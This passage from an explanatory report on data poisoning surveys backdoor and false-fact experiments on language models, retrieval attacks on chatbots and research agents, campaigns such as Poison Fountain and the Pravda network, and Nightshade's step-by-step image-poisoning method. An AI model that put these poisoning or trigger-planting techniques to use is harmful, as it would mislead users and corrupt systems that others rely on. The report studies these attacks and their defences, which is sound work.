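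The table also suggests that clean text may dilute this kind of poison. The same 50,000 documents worked far better in the smaller model, which was trained on less than half as much text. This is weak evidence, though. At the full dose, three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model gave results from 0.3% to 9.4%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a model with 4 billion weights. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. Attempts with 750 could fail even when those examples made up 49% of the training data. This attack needed more poisoned examples than the gibberish attack.

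Adding clean data can even make poison work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

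Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists help by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so nothing there indicates which of them goes with German. The clean lists include the same task without Michael or the hidden influence of German, which makes the name the better explanation for that influence. The effect needs clean data of a similar kind, and unrelated examples weakened it. It also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

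Percentages remain useful for measuring general damage, which is the aim of some campaigns such as Poison Fountain. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with clean ones and measured how much worse they predicted normal text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoning rate)ᵃ

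C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both changed with the model's size and the length of its training. If a were 1, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage from a fixed amount of poison to about a tenth. An attacker trying to make a model worse at everything therefore can't assume that a few hundred documents will be enough, whatever the model's size.

### Medical misinformation

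A false medical claim can do harm without a trigger, because anyone who asks about the subject may receive it. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), using The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced some of its text with false medical articles written by a language model, trained new models on the result and had clinicians judge the new models' answers.

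In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a clean one. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate.

A rise of 4.8% is a small effect from a small dose, much weaker than the near-total control that the gibberish trigger gives. Most people asking the poisoned model about vaccines wouldn't have noticed a change, but the harm could still add up if millions of people used it.

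The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. As with PoisonGPT, a broad test can miss errors about a few subjects. Small models also tend to do poorly on medical exam questions, which probably left the scores little room to fall. But that can't be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that existing models fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples also kept their scores on three of these benchmarks, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. A good score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model's training data.

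### Rare triggers and contested facts

The vaccine attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish attack and achieved much less. The comparison isn't exact, since the models, documents and measures of success all differed, but there is good reason to expect a gap, because plenty of clean text discusses vaccines and mostly contradicts the planted claims, while clean text almost never contains the gibberish trigger and so does nothing to counteract that attack.

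As a rough approximation, suppose a model repeats a claim in proportion to how often its training text makes it. If 250 poisoned documents show what follows a trigger and no other document mentions it, the model learns about the trigger entirely from the poison, no matter how large the dataset is. If 250 poisoned documents call a vaccine dangerous and 10,000 others call it safe, the poison makes up only 2.4% of the documents on the vaccine's safety. A dataset ten times larger would probably contain about 100,000 documents calling it safe, and the poison's share would fall to 0.25%.

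Real models don't simply count documents, and they may give some sources more weight than others. But the example shows why the 250-document result doesn't apply to false facts. Planting a false fact depends on how much of the text about its subject is poisoned, and that share can be high even when the poison is a tiny part of the whole dataset.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They scaled up their 2,000 articles in proportion to the amount of training text. That would be a large overestimate for a rare trigger, but it may be about right for vaccines, because the amount of accurate text about them grows too. The cost is so low that an overestimate would hardly affect the attacker's budget. Getting 40,000 articles into the training data would be harder than paying for them.

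Medical subjects that are rarely mentioned in the training data should be easier to poison. In The Pile, depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest, according to the supplementary data from Alber and colleagues. A few hundred false pages about an obscure drug might outnumber the accurate ones.

Graf and colleagues tested milder claims, for example that Boeing is better than Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and measured how often each one favoured the attacker's choice. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised that rate by 19 percentage points in the largest model. Further training on clean example conversations reduced the increase to 2.6 points in the largest model, and from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest.

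Zhang and colleagues found that similar biases did survive later training, in models with up to 7 billion weights. The two experiments used different later training, and Graf and colleagues tried only three pairs of companies, so it isn't clear which result better predicts what would happen to a commercial chatbot.

Researchers have also planted false facts to study how deeply a model can believe them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. This variety was a major reason the belief carried over to related questions.

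Training was effective at implanting plausible falsehoods. A model trained on the false claim that people bake cakes at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and models usually maintained such claims when another model argued against them. Editing the weights directly, the general approach behind PoisonGPT, was much less effective on these tests.

Planted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used that law in physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

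Beyond a certain point, adding more documents can have little further effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights on 40 false facts. The rate at which it accepted them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

These fine-tuning experiments make the attack easier than it would be in real pretraining, since the false documents arrive late and make up much of the new data. The experiments don't measure how many web pages it would take to plant the same false claim in a commercial chatbot, but they suggest that an attacker would be more likely to succeed with a plausible claim on an obscure subject than with the claim that vaccines contain microchips.

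## Campaigns to feed false text to public chatbots

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to get false text into the answers of public chatbots. Some wanted to sabotage the models, while others wanted to defend a government or sell a product. Where a campaign clearly changed a chatbot's answers, retrieval usually explains the change much better than training does. Nobody has shown that any campaign damaged the weights of a major model, though news reports tend to call all of these campaigns data poisoning.

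### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of what followed. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Claude wasn't. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

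Despite the title of Schneier's post, Google's and OpenAI's systems almost certainly retrieved the page while answering, rather than learning its contents in training. Fetching a page takes seconds, whereas both companies would have had to collect the page, train on it and release an updated model within a day, and their models would have had to learn the ranking from that single page. The effect of Germain's edit also points to retrieval, because editing a website doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained on it.

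A comment under Schneier's post suggests an even shorter delay. Schneier published at 7:01 a.m., and at 10:42 a reader pasted in Grok's answer to the hot-dog question, which said that Germain had invented the championship and that Schneier's blog had covered the stunt. If the comment is genuine, Grok was using a page less than four hours old, and retrieval had begun to correct the falsehood as quickly as it had spread it.

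The subject made the trick easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic, so one page could easily dominate it. Researchers call this a "data void", a subject on which good sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists.

Speed is only one way to distinguish reading from learning. An outsider can make several checks without seeing a company's training data:

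| Check | If the chatbot read the claim | If the model learned the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare dates | The claim can be hours old | The claim must be older than the model's last training |
| Turn off web search | The claim should disappear | The claim should remain |
| Correct or delete every copy | The answer soon changes | The answer lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Look at the sources | The answer often links to the page | The answer needs no link |

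These checks can mislead. If a chatbot repeats a claim soon after publication, that is strong evidence of retrieval, but a long delay isn't evidence that the model learned the claim in training, since chatbots also retrieve old pages. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old Reddit joke. With search turned off, a model may also agree with a false claim just because the question assumed it was true. A careful tester would therefore ask the same question of a version trained before the claim was published.

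### A president dead of rabies

The Reddit group r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison. Its members post absurd false news, hoping AI systems will repeat it. In one running joke, Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A later post claimed that Donald Trump had also died of rabies, on 7 June 2026, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told him that a bite from Vance would give him superpowers.

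By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary was stating that Trump had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited an unrelated ABC News report and a false article on WKNA49, a site that had picked up the story. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

The link to WKNA49 is good evidence that the system read the story. The dates also fit, since the answer appeared less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo also relies on models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). It couldn't have retrained Anthropic's model or OpenAI's closed ones, so it probably fixed the answer by changing which pages the system used or how it used them.

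Even so, AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the claim, and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the incident, used it as an example of data poisoning. The posts may still become training data, because developers value Reddit's conversations. But a future model would also train on many accurate articles about Trump, including some about this hoax.

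Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group "is clearly satire". The satire is clear to anyone who visits the group, but DuckDuckGo's users saw a plain statement with two sources and no indication that the story had started as a joke.

### Reddit comments and product recommendations

Advertisers have more to gain from this weakness than pranksters do. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested how much a single comment could change the recommendations of "deep-research agents". These agents run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations.

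The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos, made up 17–23% of what the systems retrieved. The same few pages kept appearing. One video turned up for 11 questions comparing products, so a single comment on a popular page could affect the answers to many questions.

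The researchers didn't post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting a product or business that doesn't exist. If a search didn't return the chosen page, the agent never saw the addition. The overall success rate is therefore a product of two numbers:

share of reports naming the fake = share of runs that found the page × share of those runs that named the fake

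For Co-STORM, the searches found the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the fake in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in about 31% of all runs. Across the three systems, the report named the fake in 38% to 51% of the runs that found the page, and never in the runs that didn't. This is strong evidence that retrieval caused the error, because the model's weights were the same in every run.

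The agents normally saw only a search engine's extract of about 25 words from each page, so the 13 added words made up about a third of what they read from that page. When they read whole Reddit threads instead, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the words, their reports still named the fake in 30–53% of the runs that included it.

Success also depended on the topic. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in at least two-thirds of the reports whose searches had found the page, while an invented cryptocurrency never appeared in more than 30%. The researchers guess that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. Its training data probably included text about cryptocurrencies that may have justified this caution.

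The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and the attack might work less well on a newer one. Testing it on commercial systems would have required posting false comments on the live web, so the researchers counted citations instead. Gemini Deep Research cited pages of this kind 623 times, or 12.1% of its citations. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figure was only three of 748 citations, which suggests that developers have some control over this risk.

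After the researchers released a draft, several online communities told them that spammers were already targeting AI answers, and a group about medical supplements changed its moderation rules. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a growing industry that tries to influence AI answers for brands, and reports that the Reddit group r/biohackers had banned discussion of peptides.

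Marketers call this work "generative engine optimisation", and much of it is ordinary advertising written with chatbots in mind. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. The useful distinction is between ordinary advertising and text that is false or hides who paid for it. Either way, the text is not data poisoning in NIST's sense if it reaches the chatbot only through a search.

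The same comments could still poison a model later, since some would get into training sets, as Graf and colleagues found. A marketer may not care which route works, but a falsehood in a model's weights would be much harder to remove than a comment on Reddit.

The retrieval attack is also difficult to defend against. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that ignoring all public comments stopped it but made the reports worse, because people often post useful comments about restaurants or cancelling a subscription. Simple software for spotting unusual text didn't reliably identify the planted sentences.

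### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites run from Moscow that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at 150, about 40 of them in Russian with names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. By May 2025 it was publishing up to 23,000 a day, a figure Pulse Z attributes to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

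Few people read these sites. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 a group called the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that they repeated the stories 33% of the time. News coverage soon attributed this to training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) does so in its headline, although the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers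 warn*. These citations also suggest that the chatbots found the articles by searching.

A second team got a far lower figure when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in April 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation, reports that the team entered 13 prompts four times per chatbot from both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

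The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for asking obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The number of citations clearly depended on the questions. Fourteen of the 34 citations came from five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard, and the other 20 came from prompts that matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia, so none came from the three prompts about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Neither 33% nor 5% measures how often an ordinary user would see Russian propaganda, since few users ask questions like these.

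The researchers conclude that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find a better source, and would have cited it across many subjects if grooming had worked. This is a good argument that the network hasn't broadly changed chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. It is a weaker argument that the network has failed, because an organisation that publishes thousands of articles a day can make up stories that nobody else covers and then be the only source on them. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Lawfare describes another Russian operation, Storm-1516, as working in much this way, spreading a story across fringe websites until AI systems pick it up.

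One of its results also fits poorly with the idea that chatbots repeat false claims simply because they retrieve Pravda articles. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which is about 14 of the 21 false answers, but almost all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have retrieved the claim from another source, agreed with a leading question or learned something false in training. The researchers didn't test these possibilities separately, and 14 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

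Later audits have not settled the dispute. For a commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, the author tried some of NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025 and found "no Pravda in sight". ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. The author calls this quick test anecdotal. However, Odessa Journal reported NewsGuard figures showing that disinformation in leading chatbots' answers had risen from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and that six of ten chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network. Such a rise could have occurred without any new learning if the chatbots had started searching the web more often.

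*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), ISD's audit of chatbots that surface Russian state media, again raised the problem of data voids. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts. A chatbot or crawler that avoids the Pravda sites could still pick up their claims from a more reputable page.

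Researchers can more directly test what a model has learned if its weights are public, because they can run it without web access. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) audits such models with prompts based on Russian disinformation and describes language as an "ideological switch" in them. But a model that answers differently in Russian may have learned this from ordinary Russian news and conversation. To attribute the difference to the Pravda network, researchers would need to show that the model had learned claims that appeared mainly on the network's sites.

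At least one developer has tried to protect its training data from these campaigns. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training text, and filtered Russian-language material by topic. Blocking known domains is easy, but it doesn't catch copies of their text on other websites.

Israeli as well as Russian government money has paid for such material. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a fake American think tank created by an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The think tank's website published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to make chatbots argue Israel's case. The column warns that such text eventually becomes training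 data, at which point the citations disappear and nobody can check the source. That could happen, but the column reports no test of whether any chatbot has changed. Half a million words is also very little compared with what others have already written about Israel.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is a project to damage AI models through their training. Red Hot Cyber, citing the technology news site The Register, reports that five people were involved, some of whom worked for major American AI companies. One organiser spoke to The Register anonymously. According to Futurism, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species on the project's website and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

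Website owners who join send AI crawlers to the project's service, which generates new text or code for each request. The code looks normal but contains logic errors. The organisers were encouraged by the study by Souly and colleagues in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the first substantial measurements in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check 322 of them by hand. The checkers found at least one defect in 68%. One news item, for example, described a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. They found no defects in the other 32%, so about a third of the supposed poison may be good training data.

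Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then ran the code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a model for programming. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They check properties such as format and duplication, but not whether the code does what it should. However, StarCoder2's training data comes from shared code collections, so the poisoned code would reach these filters only if someone uploaded it to one of those collections.

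Using another AI model to find the errors may not solve the problem. Six language models given the same instructions as the human checkers showed only poor to moderate agreement with them, while the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly. This result is worse for the filtering argument than the StarCoder2 test, because developers increasingly use models to grade their data.

Some of this material has already reached Common Crawl, a public web archive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents there from three addresses mentioned on Reddit. The documents included output from Poison Fountain and from "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. The true number is probably higher, because other websites may serve the same material without announcing it, and AI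 companies don't publish what their crawlers collect.

Comparing the 564 documents with the 250 that planted a backdoor is misleading, because Poison Fountain's responses are nearly all different. One may name the wrong team and another may reverse a condition, so a model can't learn a single behaviour from them. They could do only general damage, which depends on the percentage of the dataset that is poisoned. Poisoning even 0.001% of a billion-document dataset would take 10,000 documents.

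### Whether any campaign has changed a major model

The only evidence that any of these campaigns damaged a major model's weights is that some planted text has reached places where developers collect training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured collection and filtering but didn't train a model on the result. NewsGuard and its critics tested chatbots with web search available, so neither could isolate what the models had learned from training.

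Proof of poisoning would require something like comparing two models trained the same way, one with the suspect text and one without. An AI company could do this at a small scale, but outsiders can't for ChatGPT or Gemini. They could instead look for a false claim that exists only in a campaign's material, then ask several versions of a model about it with search turned off. If the claim appeared only in versions trained after the campaign began, that would be decent evidence of poisoning. None of these audits reports such a result.

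The lack of proof that the campaigns have worked is weak evidence that they have failed, since a slight rise in coding errors would be nearly impossible to trace to Poison Fountain. It is much stronger evidence against the more dramatic claims, because a campaign that made a popular chatbot noticeably worse would have left plenty of signs for researchers to find.

### The argument over poisoning as protest

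Supporters of poisoning have different aims. The insider quoted by Futurism argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". In *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, one commenter described it as a kind of copy protection, in which companies that take data without paying get poison instead of the real data. Another thought that making AI worse for a while would allow more time to stop it altogether.

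A more principled defence is that poisoning is civil disobedience. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, summarises an article in The Conversation that likens it to strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. Artists who protect their pictures with Nightshade make a related argument. Wilkowski is unconvinced, partly because many of these attacks have little reach and companies can update their defences.

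The argument for deterrence is the most promising, but it requires a way for companies that follow websites' crawling rules to avoid the poison. Many websites list what crawlers may collect in a file called robots.txt. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's own server returns generated content even when a crawler requests that file. Participating website owners could still publish clear rules on their own sites, but the project's stated aim is to damage AI whether or not a company follows them.

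Many people in these communities doubt that the tools work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads that made testable claims about such tools. People expected filters to remove the tools' output in 16 of the threads and to let it through in 11. So far, the second group looks closer to right about public filters for code. But output that gets through a filter doesn't necessarily do harm. Ford told AdNews that AI companies are "prepared to take the poisoning" because Reddit's real conversations are still worth having.

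Critics also object that these campaigns hurt the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. This objection is strongest against planted text that works through retrieval, because it can mislead a user the same day, while the AI company has to do little more than issue a correction. The rabies story was easy to check, but someone who copies subtly broken code or buys a supplement because a chatbot recommended it may never learn that a campaign was involved.

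## Nightshade: how altered images corrupt an image generator

Nightshade alters a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to a person, but an image generator represents it with numbers that resemble those for a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago posted their paper on the attack in October 2023 and presented it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

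In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers continued training an already trained model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a popular open generator, on 100,000 pictures, and fewer than 100 altered ones were enough to corrupt a prompt. Their other results suggest that corrupting a common concept in a large model trained from scratch would take thousands of altered pictures.

### Concept sparsity

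The attack depends on what Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. Even an enormous training set can contain few pictures of any particular thing. They examined LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures that developers often use to train image generators. Over 92% of its concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures.

An attacker who wants to change how a model draws dragons therefore has to outweigh mainly the pictures of dragons and closely related things, not all 600 million pictures in the collection. Shan and colleagues counted captions that were close in meaning to "dragon" as well as those that used the word, and together these made up 0.104% of the collection, or about 624,000 pictures.

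An image generator learns thousands of concepts, and for most of them, poisoned images compete with relatively few clean ones in the training data. The same reasoning applied to false claims about vaccines.

### The simple attack with wrong captions

Shan and colleagues first tried a dirty-label attack, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In an interview in *Meet Nightshade* (Keegan, 2023), Shan said that anyone could do this by posting a picture of a cat and changing its alt text to "a picture of a dog". Corrupting one concept took 500 to 1,000 mismatched pairs. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) reproduces examples from SDXL in which the damage is apparent with 1,000 pairs but not with 500.

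Shan told Keegan that these pairs are fairly easy to remove, because people and many automatic systems can tell that the caption is wrong. Developers may also remove the poison without trying to. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation for 13 image generators. Since OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023, every developer that disclosed its captioning method had used a model to write the captions. A captioning model would normally describe the cat as a cat, which turns the pair into a good training example.

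Nightshade is a clean-label attack, so a picture captioned "dog" looks like a dog. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues note that its changes to the picture don't mislead captioning models. A machine-written caption will therefore probably still mention the dog, allowing the attack to proceed.

### How Nightshade alters a picture

Most current generators use an image encoder to convert each picture from pixels into a shorter list of numbers, which is its position in feature space. The generator learns which positions go with which captions. When someone enters a prompt, the generator produces a new list of numbers, and a decoder turns this into a picture.

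Developers normally leave the encoder unchanged while they train or update the rest of the generator, according to *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024). An attacker with a copy of the encoder can therefore calculate in advance how the generator will represent a picture.

The attacker chooses a concept to corrupt, called C, and another concept that the model should draw in its place, called A. If C is "dog" and A is "cat", the attack goes as follows:

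1. The attacker collects captioned pictures of dogs and keeps those whose captions are closest to the concept "dog" in feature space. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" would do well, while "hot dog stand" would not.
2. The attacker asks an image generator for "a photo of cat" many times. The results are called anchor images.
3. For each dog picture, the attacker takes one anchor image and computes a small change to the dog's pixels that moves its position close to the cat's.
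4. The attacker puts the altered dog picture online with its dog caption.

The third step searches for the change, δ, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖_LPIPS − p, 0)

Here x is the original picture of a dog, x + δ is the altered picture, and xᵃ is the anchor image of a cat. F is the image encoder, so F(x + δ) and F(xᵃ) are the two lists of numbers. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds the results. This first part gets smaller as the altered picture moves closer to the cat image in feature space.

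The second part limits the visible damage. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look and is designed to agree with people's judgements. ‖δ‖_LPIPS is the LPIPS difference between the original dog picture and the altered one. The limit, p, is 0.07 in the paper. "Max" selects the larger of the two values in the brackets, so a change within the limit has no penalty. The number α sets how heavily exceeding the limit is penalised.

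In this example, the picture shows a brown dog on a beach. Each feature list has only two numbers, though real ones are far longer. The dog is at (1, 0) and the cat is at (0, 1). All the values in the table are invented, and α is 10.

| Version of the dog picture | Position | Squared distance from the cat | LPIPS difference | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
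| Slightly altered | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Heavily altered | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The heavily altered version is closest to the cat, but it exceeds the limit by 0.05, which adds a penalty of 0.50. The slightly altered version has the lowest total, so the program selects it. In practice, the program reaches such a version gradually by repeatedly calculating how each pixel should change to reduce the total and making a small adjustment.

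If a developer later trains on this picture, the encoder turns it into a list of numbers close to the cat's, and the generator receives those numbers with the caption "a dog on a beach". The generator adjusts its weights to connect "dog" with those numbers. After enough similar examples, a request for a dog produces the numbers for a cat, and the decoder turns them into an ordinary picture of a cat.

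Researchers can check this by mapping which parts of a generated picture the model connects with each word. Shan's dissertation includes maps for a model in which the attack replaced "hat" with "banana". The part of the picture that the poisoned model connects with "hat" is a banana.

### Why a few consistent pictures can win

Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background. Some show a dog only in a corner, and some have poor captions. Training on each picture shifts the model's weights in a slightly different direction, and many of these shifts cancel out.

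Nightshade removes much of this variation. The anchor images all come from the same simple prompt, so they tend to show typical, clearly visible cats. The chosen captions are also unusually close to "dog". The poisoned pictures therefore all shift the weights in much the same direction.

When a developer updates a finished model, a few poisoned pictures could have as much effect as many clean ones. The model already draws dogs well, so another clean picture of a dog mostly teaches it details of that picture. As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 clean pictures each shift the weights by one unit in a random direction. Their combined shift would be only about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. A hundred poisoned pictures that each shift the weights by one unit in the same direction would have an equal effect.

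This explanation exaggerates the poison's advantage. Once the model starts drawing cats when asked for dogs, the clean pictures no longer shift it in random directions, because they all correct the same mistake. A model trained from scratch also has to learn what a dog is, so the clean pictures shift it in a common direction from the start. That may be why the attack needs more poisoned pictures when there are more clean ones.

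### What the experiments found

Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures. They also further trained three already trained generators, Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 pictures each. To judge the results, they used human raters and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches text.

Nightshade succeeded about 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% with 200. The simple attack needed far more, 500 to 1,000 pairs, and Nightshade's altered pictures have the further advantage of believable captions.

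The damage also spread to concepts that nobody had poisoned. Shan and colleagues measured each concept's distance in feature space from the poisoned one. A concept closer than 4.8 counts as related. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against SDXL.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% | 96% | 97% |
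| Up to 3 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The 5–6% in the bottom row probably reflects ordinary mistakes, since Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues found that an unpoisoned version of Stable Diffusion failed about 9% of the time on a similar test. But the poisoning spread strongly enough to closely related concepts that a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". A developer who checks only the most obvious word may therefore underestimate the damage.

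Wu, Yu and colleagues saw the same kind of spread in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They poisoned generators so that a harmless prompt, such as a request for a photo of a cat, would produce a hateful meme. Other prompts then began to produce similar memes, and they traced this to the similarity between the concepts in the prompts. The effect helps someone who wants to spoil a model, but it makes an attack on one prompt harder to hide.

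An artist usually won't know which encoder a future developer will use, so Shan and colleagues also computed the poison with one model and trained another on it. The attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. But Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, including Shan and three other members of the Nightshade team, later wrote that clean-label poison made for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models".

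These statements are hard to reconcile. The later one introduces a different attack, which tricks captioning models into writing false captions, and includes no measurements. The 72% figure is better evidence for the four models in the original experiment. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and some were closely related. According to Ding and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same image encoder as the first version, while SDXL has a retrained one with the same design. The result may not hold for generators with very different encoders.

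The poison also persisted through later training. After Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean pictures, the attack still worked 84% of the time. But if those pictures had the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetics, only about 200 of them would have been related to dragons.

### Are fewer than 100 pictures enough?

A hundred altered pictures made up only 0.1% of the 100,000 used to update SDXL, but a much larger share of those relevant to the attack. If the update had the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetics, it would have included about 104 pictures related to dragons. For over 92% of concepts, fewer than 40 captions would have named the concept.

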